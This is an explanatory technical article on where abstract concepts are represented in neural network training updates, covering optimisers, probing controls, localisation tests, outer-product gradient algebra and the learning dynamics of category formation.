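# Where an abstract concept is represented in a neural network's learning update

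## What a training step is and what it means to locate a concept in it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the data. Most research on what networks learn looks at the weights after training, or at the signals that pass through the network. Some researchers instead study the changes themselves, and ask whether a concept such as gender, refusal or a grammatical rule is represented in an identifiable part of them. Answering that question requires defining what a single change consists of and what would count as finding a concept in it.

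### The training step

A neural network's weights are arranged in matrices, which are grouped into layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by its matrices, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The vector a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Activations vary with the input, while weights change only in training. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

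The loss is a single number that grows as the output gets worse. For a language model it is high when the token that really came next had a low probability. Computing it over all the training data before every change would cost far too much, so the training algorithm takes a batch, a small sample of the data, and averages the loss over that. Write θ for all the weights together. The parameter gradient, g, has one entry for each weight: the rate at which the batch's loss rises as that weight rises, with every other weight held still. The plainest training step moves each weight a short way against its entry:

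new θ = old θ − η × g

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) set it at 0.01 for their face classifiers in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, a study of how much private data leaks through shared updates. At that rate, a weight of 0.500 with a gradient entry of 2 becomes 0.480. The update is −η × g, and the next step starts from the new weights with a new batch. Software computes all the entries of g in one backward pass from the last layer to the first. At each layer it computes an error signal, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activation. The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of the incoming activation and the error signal.

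Large models rarely take this plain step. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on large language models, gives the Adam optimiser and its variants as the common choice. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave each weight its own step size, which depends on two running averages:

m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

new θ = old θ − α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Every operation acts on each weight separately. The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero, α replaces the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The suggested settings are 0.001 for α, 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂.

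If one weight has a gradient entry of 1 at every step and another has 0.001, plain gradient descent moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. Under Adam, the ratio m̂/√v̂ is 1 for both, so each moves by α. The raw gradient therefore lies almost along the first weight's axis, while Adam's update is at 45 degrees to that axis. A weight whose gradient entries keep changing sign barely moves, because m̂ averages towards zero and v̂ does not. Adam's update also depends on earlier batches. Once training is under way, the current batch's gradient has a coefficient of one tenth in m, and the gradients from earlier batches share the other nine tenths.

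Newer optimisers produce updates that differ more from the gradient. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes training most of the model's matrices with an optimiser called Muon. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon takes the running average of the gradient and brings all those strengths to about 1, so a faint pattern ends up as strong in the update as a dominant one. The same training recipe also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the batch contains. For a successor model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes splitting some matrices into blocks before applying Muon, so the update also depends on how the weights are grouped.

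Such rescaling is called preconditioning. With preconditioning, a concept found in the raw gradient may make up a larger or smaller share of the update than of the gradient, or point in a different direction, so a researcher has to check whether a given result concerns the gradient or the update.

### Concepts, directions and probes

A concept is a category or property shared by inputs or outputs that differ in wording or appearance. The words, tokens or pixels in which it appears are its surface form. For example, a restaurant chain might train a language model further on its menus, where the description of every dish with nuts ends with an allergy warning. The menus list almond cake, walnut bread and hazelnut ice cream. The concept is "contains nuts", and the words "almond", "walnut" and "hazelnut" are its surface forms. Marzipan and baklava also fall under the concept, although they are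 not on these menus and neither word contains the name of a nut.

The philosopher Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes inferences such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. On this account, having a concept requires certain abilities but not consciousness. Researchers mostly pick out a concept by a set of examples, but one set of examples fits many meanings. Almond cake, walnut bread and hazelnut ice cream all contain nuts, but they also all come from the bakery or the dessert counter. An experiment that uses only these three foods to study the concept of nuts could end up studying desserts instead.

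Researchers often look for a concept as a direction, which is a vector in either activation space or weight space. In a typical model with seven billion weights, a direction in activation space has 4,096 numbers, one for each entry of a layer's activation. A direction in weight space has seven billion, one for each weight, and every update is a vector in this space. A direction need not line up with a single neuron (one entry of an activation) or a single weight.

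A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a concept from a network's internal vectors. In the usual method, described by Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, they run the network on labelled inputs, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict the labels from those activations. Researchers can apply the same method to updates by labelling each update according to the batch that produced it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues that the mapping can also run in reverse, from property to vector.

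High accuracy alone is weak evidence, since a probe with enough capacity can learn the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which it can do only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. When labelling words by part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer did about as well on the real labels, at 97.3 percent, but scored 92.8 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

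*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives a word the same label, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, which makes the task trivial and unlike natural language. Later work cited by Belinkov found that paper's own alternative almost equivalent to these controls, both in theory and in practice. For updates, it matters more that the control matches the likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from failed internal states along a chain of reasoning. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. For the menus, the matching control would shuffle the nut labels among desserts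 only.

### What "where" can mean

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways of studying a network. One is to take it apart and work out what each piece does. The other is to start from a human concept and look for pieces that match. Asking where "contains nuts" sits in the menu update takes the second approach, and the question can mean several things that are easily confused.

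A layer is the coarsest location one can give for a concept, but even that may be too fine, since Räz cites evidence that some features spread over several consecutive layers. Matrices and neurons are smaller units, but a network's functions do not divide neatly among them. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the neurons that changed most on the nut menus may also serve purposes unrelated to food. A direction in weight space avoids this problem by combining small changes across every matrix. Such a direction may exist even when a neuron-by-neuron search finds nothing.

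One can also ask which training examples put the concept in the update. The answer is a list of examples rather than a location in the network, and even a complete list doesn't identify which weights moved. Adam makes the list harder to compile because each step combines gradients from the current batch and many earlier ones.

The largest gradients in a training step may not show where a concept is represented. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of interpretability methods, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that choosing what to study by the size of its gradient favours components that may have no causal importance.

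### Five tests of a localisation claim

Suppose someone claims that the concept "contains nuts" is located in one part, C, of the accumulated update, which is the total change to the weights over the menu training. C might be the change to one layer, or the component of the change along one direction. Before the training, the model put a warning on 5 percent of dishes with nuts, and afterwards it puts one on 85 percent.

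*Readability* means that a probe can decode the concept from C. To test this, the researcher runs the training many times, some on menus with nut dishes and some on menus without, and gives the probe only C from each run. The claim passes if the probe tells the two kinds of run apart better than a control probe that can use only the dessert counter.

*Sufficiency* means that C alone changes the behaviour. To test this, the researcher adds only C to the old weights. If the model then warns about 69 percent of nut dishes, C has produced 64 of the full update's 80 percentage points, or four fifths.

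To test *necessity*, the researcher repeats the training and removes C's share from every step. If the warnings stay near 5 percent, the model could not learn them without C. Subtracting C once, after training has finished, takes less compute but shows only that the trained model's behaviour depends on C. Other weights might still have learned the warnings if C had been unavailable from the start.

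*Specificity* means that unrelated behaviour does not change. For components of a finished model, Barez and colleagues score it as the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of the effects on the target and control behaviours. If adding C raises warnings on nut dishes by 64 points, but also raises shellfish warnings by 32 points and nut warnings on plain bread by 32 points, the score is 64/128, or one half. This result needs a comparison with a random part of the update of the same size, since almost any large enough change to the weights will disturb something. Barez and colleagues also ask for random comparisons in their necessity and sufficiency tests.

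*Abstraction* means that the effect carries over to surface forms not in the training data. An easy test uses rewordings, such as "cake made with almonds" for "almond cake". Barez and colleagues measure this by dividing the variance of an effect across paraphrases by its mean square and subtracting the result from one, so the score is 1 when every paraphrase gives the same effect. A harder test uses marzipan and baklava. Even if the effect carries over to these, the update may only have attached a new behaviour to a category that the old weights already supported, since the original training data very likely included texts that connect marzipan with almonds.

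Reviewers elsewhere in interpretability have proposed similar lists of requirements. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that anyone who claims to have found the circuit behind a task should compare it with null baselines and show that it is sufficient, necessary, robust on held-out data and stable across random starting points.

### Why passing one test does not imply passing another

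Readability is the easiest test to pass, especially for updates. Melis and colleagues trained a network to classify faces by gender, then trained a second classifier to judge from the updates alone whether the people in a batch wore sunglasses. It separated the batches perfectly, although sunglasses had almost no correlation with gender in the data. A gradient is partly a product of activations, so it contains traces of whatever the layer computed, including properties that the training was not meant to teach. The leak can be even cruder in text, because the table that turns words into vectors gets a nonzero gradient only in the rows for words that occur in the batch. Melis and colleagues used those rows to identify almost perfectly which kind of doctor a batch of reviews concerned, since words like "pregnancy" and "delivery" indicated obstetricians. A probe on the menu update could do equally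 well by detecting a change in the row for "almond", but it would be detecting a surface form and would lack that cue if the text said "marzipan" instead.

Studies of activations have documented well that a probe can decode information the model does not use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes for a grammatical property in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They then removed from the activations every direction the probes had relied on and measured how well the model could still predict words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing that information left word prediction very slightly better than before. Removing broad parts of speech cut word prediction accuracy from 94 percent to 62, while removing the same number of random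 directions cut it only to 90, which is good evidence that the model uses parts of speech. Removing grammatical dependencies cut accuracy to 7 percent, but the random control also fell to 12, so most of the damage came from deleting 738 directions of any kind. Across the six properties they tried, probe accuracy bore almost no relation to importance. Six is a small sample, and as Barez and colleagues note, a model may hold the same information twice, so an unchanged score does not prove disuse. Even so, a probe's success at decoding a property does not establish that the model needs it.

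Showing that a part is sufficient is a stronger result, but it does not establish a location either. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) took 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) which earlier work had linked to truthful answers. They searched for the best possible edit at those heads, and it made the model about as truthful as retraining all the heads did. The same procedure at 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough alone, and none of the five had scored well with a probe. The study covers one model and one concept, and its edits were optimised, which gives any location a good chance of passing. Part of an actual training update is a fairer candidate. Even so, the finding is a strong reason to try the same test at other locations before naming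 one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports a related mismatch, in which a standard method for tracing where a model stores a fact did not help in choosing which layer to edit to replace it.

When there is redundancy, a change can be sufficient without being necessary. If two layers of the menu model each learned the warning, either change would be enough on its own, so neither would be necessary. A change can also be necessary without being sufficient. The model might need a matrix near the output to write any warning, so blocking that matrix's update would prevent the nut warnings even if the matrix had nothing to do with nuts. The specificity test helps here, because the same block would also stop the model from learning to warn about shellfish. But a specific update isn't necessarily abstract. An update that affects only the words almond, walnut and hazelnut is specific but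 misses marzipan. An update that puts a warning on every dish covers marzipan but isn't specific, because it also puts a warning on plain bread.

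## What the algebra says one update contains

The gradient for a weight matrix has the same simple form whatever the network is learning. We can use this form to work out what a single update contains and how much a step on one training example changes the network's behaviour on others.

### The gradient for one matrix

Take a matrix W inside a network and a single token of text. The layer receives an activation x and computes an output z = xW. The error signal δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Now raise one weight, in row i and column j, by a small amount h. Only the j-th output changes, by xᵢ × h, so the loss changes by xᵢ × h × δⱼ. Dividing by h gives the gradient entry for that weight:

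gradient entry (i, j) = xᵢ × δⱼ

The table of all these products is the outer product of x and δ. If x = (1, 2) and δ = (3, 0, −1), the table's rows are (3, 0, −1) and (6, 0, −2). Every row is a multiple of δ and every column is a multiple of x. A concept can therefore enter the gradient for one token only through the activation that reached the layer or the error signal that came back to it.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so the gradient for one token has rank at most one. A text of n tokens contributes n outer products, so its gradient has rank at most n. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) proved this bound in *Backward Lens* and checked it on two language models, GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. They took 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements with false replacement answers, and computed the gradient that would push the model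 towards each replacement. In every layer but the last, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5 percent of the time. In the last layer the rank was one, because only the final token's prediction counted towards the loss and no later attention step could pass error back to the other tokens.

Ordinary training uses much larger batches. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, trained models with 65,536 tokens in each batch and activations of 4,096 entries. A matrix with 4,096 rows cannot have a rank above 4,096, so at that batch size the bound adds no further restriction. Different sets of activations and error signals can also add up to the same matrix, so a researcher who has only the sum cannot, in general, recover the pairs that produced it.

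### The error signal at the output

A language model's last matrix turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each column of that matrix is a vector that stands for one token, its embedding. The model converts the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target, the token that really came next. The loss rises with the target's score at a rate of p − 1, where p is the target's probability. It rises with any other token's score at a rate equal to that token's own probability. Passing these rates back through the output matrix multiplies each by its token's embedding and adds the results:

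error signal = (average of all embeddings, weighted by probability) − (embedding of the target)

Suppose a model given "Lionel Messi plays for" assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Barcelona", 0.3 to "Madrid" and 0.1 to "Paris", and the target is "Paris". The error signal is 0.6 times the embedding of "Barcelona", plus 0.3 times that of "Madrid", minus 0.9 times that of "Paris". The target's coefficient is the largest in magnitude, as Katz and colleagues point out. Because training subtracts the gradient, the step adds the embedding of "Paris" and subtracts the other two, each scaled by its coefficient. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* separates the part of the gradient that raises the correct token from the part that lowers the others. In small models whose progress has stalled, these two parts come to oppose each other completely, so the loss cannot improve along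 one without getting worse along the other.

Embeddings overlap, so pushing towards one token also pushes towards its neighbours. Godey and Artzi examined this in GPT-2 models with the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When the target was "May", the error signal passed back through the output matrix also favoured other months, along with "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem", which resemble "May" in grammar or spelling but make no sense in a date. When the target was "1907", it also favoured nearby years and a few unrelated fragments such as "metry". The error signal for one month therefore contains some of the concept of a month, mixed with properties of the word itself.

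The mixing is heavy because an activation has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. Across five families of models, Godey and Artzi found that the part of the gradient lost at the output matrix was 95 to 99 percent as long as the whole gradient. The surviving part is at right angles to the lost part, so its length is about 14 to 31 percent of the whole. They regard this as harmful and have evidence that it can be. They trained a small model on an artificial language in which each text repeats a single symbol. With 131,072 symbols and activations of 576 entries, the model could represent the pattern but failed to learn it at any learning rate they tried. But overlap is also useful for abstraction, because without it a step towards one month could not affect the others.

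### Imprint and shift

Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream. An MLP can be described as a set of neurons, each with two vectors. The first vector, stored in the first matrix, is a pattern, and the neuron becomes more active the better the incoming activation matches it. The second vector, stored in the second matrix, is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, in proportion to how active it is.

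Katz and colleagues applied the outer-product formula to both matrices. A step changes each neuron's pattern in the first matrix by a multiple of x, the incoming activation. If the same activation comes in again, its match with neuron j's pattern has changed by −η × δⱼ × |x|², where |x| is the length of x, so the neuron is easier or harder to activate with that input, depending on the sign of δⱼ. In the second matrix, a step subtracts a multiple of the error signal from the output vector of every active neuron, which near the top of the network means adding the target's embedding. They call the first change "imprint" and the second "shift". Together, the two changes make the layer respond to a particular input by moving its output towards a particular token.

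To see this in real gradients, they used the logit lens, a 2020 method that multiplies an internal vector by the output matrix and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. As far as they knew, nobody had applied it to gradients before. They edited a medium-sized GPT-2 to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris" instead of "Barcelona". In layer 14, the activation at the word "for" scored highest on "Team", and the one at "plays" scored highest on "football" and "golf". The error signal at "for" scored lowest on "Paris" and "Copenhagen", so subtracting it promotes those cities. The update therefore tied a context about teams to an output of "Paris". In the largest GPT-2, the error signals were large at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the last token about a quarter to halfway through the layers, and close to zero elsewhere.

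These readings are less clear in early layers and not always clean in later ones. When Katz and colleagues edited Llama2-7B to give the BBC as Eddy Cue's employer, "BBC" ranked only third from the bottom at the last token. They could often read the old answer, "Apple", at the top, which fits an update that removes it. All of this is evidence that the updates can be read.

### An edit built from the formula

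Katz and colleagues also tested whether the two vectors are enough to change what a model does. They used no backward pass. They ran the prompt through the largest GPT-2 once, recorded the input to the second MLP matrix of layer 35 at the last token, and added the outer product of that input and the target's embedding to the matrix. They compared this "forward pass shift" with ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer and with ROME, an established editing method, on 1,000 CounterFact edits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For neighbouring prompts, which concern similar subjects, the old answer is still correct, so a good edit should not change that score.

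| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 |
| Forward pass shift | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 |

The shortcut does almost exactly what fine-tuning does, including its failures, which is good evidence that one activation and one token embedding account for most of the useful part of this gradient. But both methods miss more than half of the paraphrases and roughly halve the accuracy on neighbouring prompts. On the five tests, the outer product is sufficient for the edited prompt but scores poorly on abstraction and specificity. Katz and colleagues suggest that neighbouring prompts activate some of the same neurons, so the edit affects them too. They also warn that such benchmarks can fail to distinguish a change in a model's knowledge from a change in its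 outputs.

### Later ways of reading parameters

The logit lens multiplies a vector from a middle layer directly by the output matrix, as if no layers lay between them. In October 2026, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, took the intervening layers into account. For a column of weights w they compute

token scores = U × J × w

where U is the output matrix and J describes how the final activation responds to small changes in the layer's output, averaged over a set of prompts. The older direct reading amounts to leaving J out. In 720 cases from nine models, they predicted the effect of a small push along a column and then made the push. The predicted direction was right for 98.0 percent of token scores. The lists of the 32 most promoted and 32 most suppressed tokens were much less accurate, and on average only 41 percent of the predicted tokens appeared in the real lists. That figure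 was 21 percent in the earliest layers they sampled and 67 percent in the latest. A reading of an early layer can thus be right about whether a token goes up or down and still name the wrong tokens as the most important.

Cui and colleagues also edited the weights. Removing the signal for a factual concept from 5 percent of the columns succeeded in 61 of 66 cases, but swapping one concept for another succeeded in 23 of 66. Some groups of columns had readable scores, such as one that separated forms of "field" from forms of "complete", but others gave mostly word fragments. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) addresses that problem by rotating a neuron's weight vector until a few tokens stand out sharply from the rest, with a penalty for moving far from the original vector.

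Both tools read finished weights, but the formula for DV-Lens is linear in w, so it could also be applied to a change in w. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) does read changes, though with the direct method. It takes the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, extracts the main directions in which each matrix's output has changed, and scores them against a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. A high score shows that the update changed how the model writes a token, but the token may have become more or less likely. All these methods can report only tokens, which limits their use for abstract concepts. For the menu model of the previous section, "contains nuts" could appear at best as a list of nut words, and a researcher would still have to find out whether the change also covers marzipan.

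### How a step on one example affects another

The outer-product formula answers part of that question directly. Suppose a step of plain gradient descent uses only example a. It changes the weight in row i and column j by −η times the i-th entry of a's activation times the j-th entry of a's error signal. The loss on another example, b, rises with that weight at a rate given by the same two entries for b. Multiplying the change by the rate and adding up over all the weights in the matrix gives

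change in loss on b ≈ −η × (x_a · x_b) × (δ_a · δ_b)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so each bracket measures how far two vectors overlap. For a whole network, we add these terms over all the matrices, and for longer texts, over all pairs of tokens. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) used this factorised form to score training examples with almost no extra computation while they trained a small GPT-2. The rule is an approximation for small steps, and in their tests its error was generally below 10 percent.

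If both overlaps are positive, a step on a also improves b. If the activations overlap but the error signals point in opposite directions, b gets worse. If either overlap is zero, b does not change, however closely a person would relate the two examples. A step therefore generalises only as far as the network's activations and error signals already overlap. For example, training the menu model on almond cake will affect its warnings about marzipan to the extent that the two already produce similar activations. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) accordingly defines two inputs as similar for a given network if a training step on one changes the output for the other.

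According to *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023), the error signals of two examples with the same label always overlap positively in a classifier's last layer, so the sign of one example's effect on the other depends only on their activations. When the labels differ, the overlap is small, and a little noise can flip its sign. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) multiplies the overlap between prediction errors by the overlap between final activations to estimate how training on one token affects another during reinforcement learning. This estimate leaves out a second term that would take much more computation.

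Overlap in a trained network extends beyond shared wording. Wang and colleagues took texts from the training data, had GPT-4 write new texts that were progressively less similar to them, and ranked about 320,000 training texts by their total effect on each new one. When a new text shared only a topic with its original, the original still ranked 146th on average, compared with about 20,900th by a standard measure of word overlap. The gradients therefore reflected something about the topic, although a shared topic is a looser relation than a shared concept.

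### A worked example

In a simple example, a layer's activations have four entries, which stand for animal, bird, fish and tool. The layer represents sparrow as (1, 1, 0, 0), trout as (1, 0, 1, 0) and hammer as (0, 0, 0, 1). Training is meant to teach the network to label animals as living things, and all animals produce the same error signal δ. Horse, which never appears in training, is represented as (1, 0, 0, 0).

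A step on sparrow alone changes the weights in two rows, animal and bird, by the same amount, so the update does not distinguish "animals are living things" from "birds are living things". Sparrow's overlap with itself is 2 and its overlap with horse is 1, so the step affects horse half as much as sparrow. It does not affect hammer, which has no overlap with sparrow.

Now average the gradient over several animals, each with a particular entry of its own. With n animals, the averaged activation has a 1 for animal and 1/n for each particular. An animal from the batch overlaps with this average by 1 + 1/n and horse overlaps with it by 1, so horse's share of the effect is

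1 / (1 + 1/n) = n / (n + 1)

The table gives the fall in loss for each word, in units of η × (δ · δ).

| Batch | Sparrow | Trout | Horse | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sparrow and trout | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Nine animals, including both | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1 | 0 |

The effect on horse is the same in every row. Its share rises from one half to nine tenths because averaging shrinks the part specific to each animal.

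Averaging over animals cannot remove a feature that they all share with other things. Suppose a fifth entry, noun, is 1 for all these words, including hammer. However many animals are in the batch, the rows for animal and noun change by the same amount, and the update affects hammer half as much as it affects horse. To separate the two rows, the batch needs nouns that are not animals and produce a different error signal. If half the batch consists of tools with the opposite error signal, −δ, the changes to the noun row cancel and those to the animal row remain.

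The example also assumes that the layer already has an entry for animal. Without one, sparrow, trout and horse would have no overlap, and a step on any number of other animals would not change the output for horse. A single step can attach a new output to an existing category, but building the category takes many steps. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyses attention-only transformers that start from very small weights. In these models, the first steps only add information to the output matrix about which token tends to follow which. Similarities between interchangeable words enter later, through products of such statistics.

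### Concepts as directions

Real networks rarely have an entry that stands for animal alone. To see what changes, describe the same layer in rotated coordinates. Replace the entries for animal and bird with two new ones:

u = (animal + bird) / √2

v = (animal − bird) / √2

Sparrow becomes (1.41, 0, 0, 0) and horse becomes (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). If the weights rotate to match, the network computes the same outputs. Rotation leaves every overlap unchanged, so under plain gradient descent every number in the table stays the same.

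The rows of the update look different, however. A large batch of varied animals used to change almost only the animal row, but now changes u and v by nearly equal amounts. The concept is a direction that runs diagonally between these two rows, so a search through single rows would not find it. A step on sparrow alone used to change two rows and now changes only u, but the update is still the same mixture of animal and bird. The number of rows an update changes is therefore weak evidence of whether it contains a single concept.

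### Limits of the algebra

The outer-product formula is exact for each matrix, but the account of what the error signal contains relies on simplifications. Katz and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, which brings an activation to a standard length before the next matrix uses it. During backpropagation, this operation divides the error signal by the activation's original length and removes the component that points along the activation. The error signal that reaches the layers below is then only roughly a sum of token embeddings. Katz and colleagues also did not study the attention matrices, and they considered single edits with fixed embeddings, whereas training from scratch also changes the embeddings.

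The relative size of the parts of an update depends partly on arbitrary choices of scale. In the worked example, doubling the entry for bird and halving the weights in its row leaves the outputs the same, but sparrow becomes (1, 2, 0, 0). Its overlap with itself is then 5, while its overlap with horse is still 1. Horse's share of a step on sparrow drops from one half to one fifth, and the bird row has the largest gradient. Many researchers who trace behaviour back to training examples correct for such differences by estimating the loss's curvature.

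The optimiser matters just as much. Adam evens out the sizes of the changes, so its first step on the batch of nine animals changes each particular's row as much as the animal row, and horse's share falls from nine tenths back to one half. If training instead uses one animal per step and cycles through the nine for a long time, each particular's row eventually moves, on average, about a third as much as the animal row, provided the error signal stays the same. Horse's share is then about three quarters.

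Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam also gives different results in different coordinates. In the rotated version of the layer, its first step on the same nine animals changes u and v equally. That combination is purely animal, so the step affects horse exactly as much as sparrow. The two versions of the network computed identical outputs before the step and learned from the same batch, but their updates contain different mixtures of animal and bird. Muon, the optimiser that equalises the strengths of a matrix's patterns, does not have this problem. Since all nine animals share one error signal, their averaged gradient is a single outer product, and Muon's first step changes only its size. Under Adam, the transfer rule no longer splits into two overlaps. Wang and colleagues used plain gradient descent as a stand-in when they scored their examples.

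## How repeated updates build an abstract category

In the previous section's animal example, a training step on sparrow also helped with horse, but only because the layer already had an entry for animal. Several research groups have worked out how training can create such an entry in simplified networks. Their theories differ on how much of the entry a single step can build.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

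Children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones. To explain this, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the learning equations of a very simple network. The network receives an item as input and is trained to output the item's properties. In their smallest example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary or petals for the rose. Each item has its own input entry, so the inputs for the canary and the salmon don't overlap. The network multiplies the input by one weight matrix and the result by a second, with no nonlinear function in between. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but learning would proceed differently.

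Saxe and colleagues represent the properties as a table with a 1 wherever an item has a property. They split this table into simple patterns, called modes, and measure each mode's strength by its singular value. Each mode pairs a way of dividing up the items with the properties that follow that division. The strongest mode, at 2.65, covers what all four items have in common. The next, at 1.73, separates animals from plants. Of the two modes with strength 1, one separates the canary from the salmon and the other separates the oak from the rose.

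An update on the canary alone mixes the distinction between animals and plants with other modes, and nothing in the update separates them. While the weights are tiny, the network predicts almost nothing, so the error is the canary's whole list of three properties. Of that list's squared length, 58 percent belongs to the mode common to all items, 25 percent to the one separating animals from plants, and 17 percent to the one separating the canary from the salmon.

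With a small learning rate, the network sees every item many times before its weights change much, so the average over all items drives the learning. Each mode then grows independently of the others. If s is a mode's strength in the data and a is its strength in the network so far, then

rate of change of a = 2a × (s − a) / τ

Here τ is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of examples, and it counts passes through the data. Growth stops when a reaches s. It is also slow at the start, because the rate contains a itself. The error signal for the first matrix comes back through the second, and the activation for the second comes through the first, so a mode that is weak in one matrix gets only a small gradient in the other. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts from a small strength a0:

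a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0)

A mode with initial strength a0 and final strength s reaches half its final strength at τ/(2s) × ln((s − a0)/a0). With a0 = 0.01, this takes about 0.95τ for a mode of strength 3 and about 2.30τ for a mode of strength 1. With 100 examples and a learning rate of 0.0001, these times are 9,500 and 23,000 single-example steps. When the stronger mode is halfway, the weaker one is at 6 percent of its final strength. In a network with a single matrix, both modes would be halfway at about 0.69τ, so the network would not learn the broad distinction earlier.

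Repetition also separates the modes. At the start, the stronger mode grows three times as fast as the weaker, which is the ratio of their strengths in the data. At 0.95τ it grows 38 times as fast. By 2.30τ it has almost stopped growing, and the weaker mode grows about 90 times as fast as the stronger. In this theory, a concept can therefore be located by when it is learned as well as by which weights change. The accumulated update over a well-chosen stretch of training can consist almost entirely of one distinction, even though no single-example step does.

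The order of learning affects how far later steps generalise. Suppose the network learns a new fact about the canary by changing only the output weights for that property. Saxe and colleagues show that the fact carries over to another item in proportion to the overlap between that item's activations and the canary's, divided by the canary's overlap with itself. The table applies their formula to the four items at three stages of training, assuming each mode is either fully learned or absent.

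| Modes present in the network | Carried over to salmon | Carried over to oak and rose |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 100% | 100% |
| Common to all, animals against plants | 100% | 21% |
| All four modes | 37% | 14% |

So the same training example about a canary at first changes the network's outputs for all items, then mainly for animals, and finally mainly for canaries. The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. When the network has learned the first two modes but not the third, it gives the salmon half of the canary's score for flying, although no training example paired salmon with flying. The third mode later cancels this error.

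These categories can't be identified reliably from individual neurons. Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from different small random weights and found that the neurons responded differently, but the similarities between the items' representations were nearly identical in both networks. The equations fix the directions only up to a rotation, so a researcher who found the animal direction in one network could not expect to find it in the same neurons of another.

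### When the order holds

A network learns broad categories before narrower ones only if the broad categories have larger singular values. Saxe and colleagues proved that they have larger values when properties pass down a family tree with occasional random changes, as in evolution. If members of each broad group have little in common and the narrower groups differ sharply from one another, the narrower distinction can have the larger singular value, and the network then learns it first.

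Some categories are too weak to learn at all. Suppose a category has K items that tend to share L properties, within a larger set of N items and M properties. Its coherence is

signal-to-noise ratio × K × L / √(N × M)

where the signal-to-noise ratio measures how much more often the shared properties occur inside the category than elsewhere. The network learns the category only if its coherence is above 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26 and passes. One with 30 of each scores 0.71 and fails, however long the training lasts. In this model a category needs enough members and enough shared consequences before repeated updates can build it.

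The exact solution requires squared error as the loss, uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate, and initial weights that are small and of similar strength in both layers. Saxe and colleagues say that it does not describe a network that already has substantial knowledge, so it does not apply to most fine-tuning. The strongest evidence that the result extends further is an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, also trained on animals and plants, which showed the same order but also used a small artificial data set.

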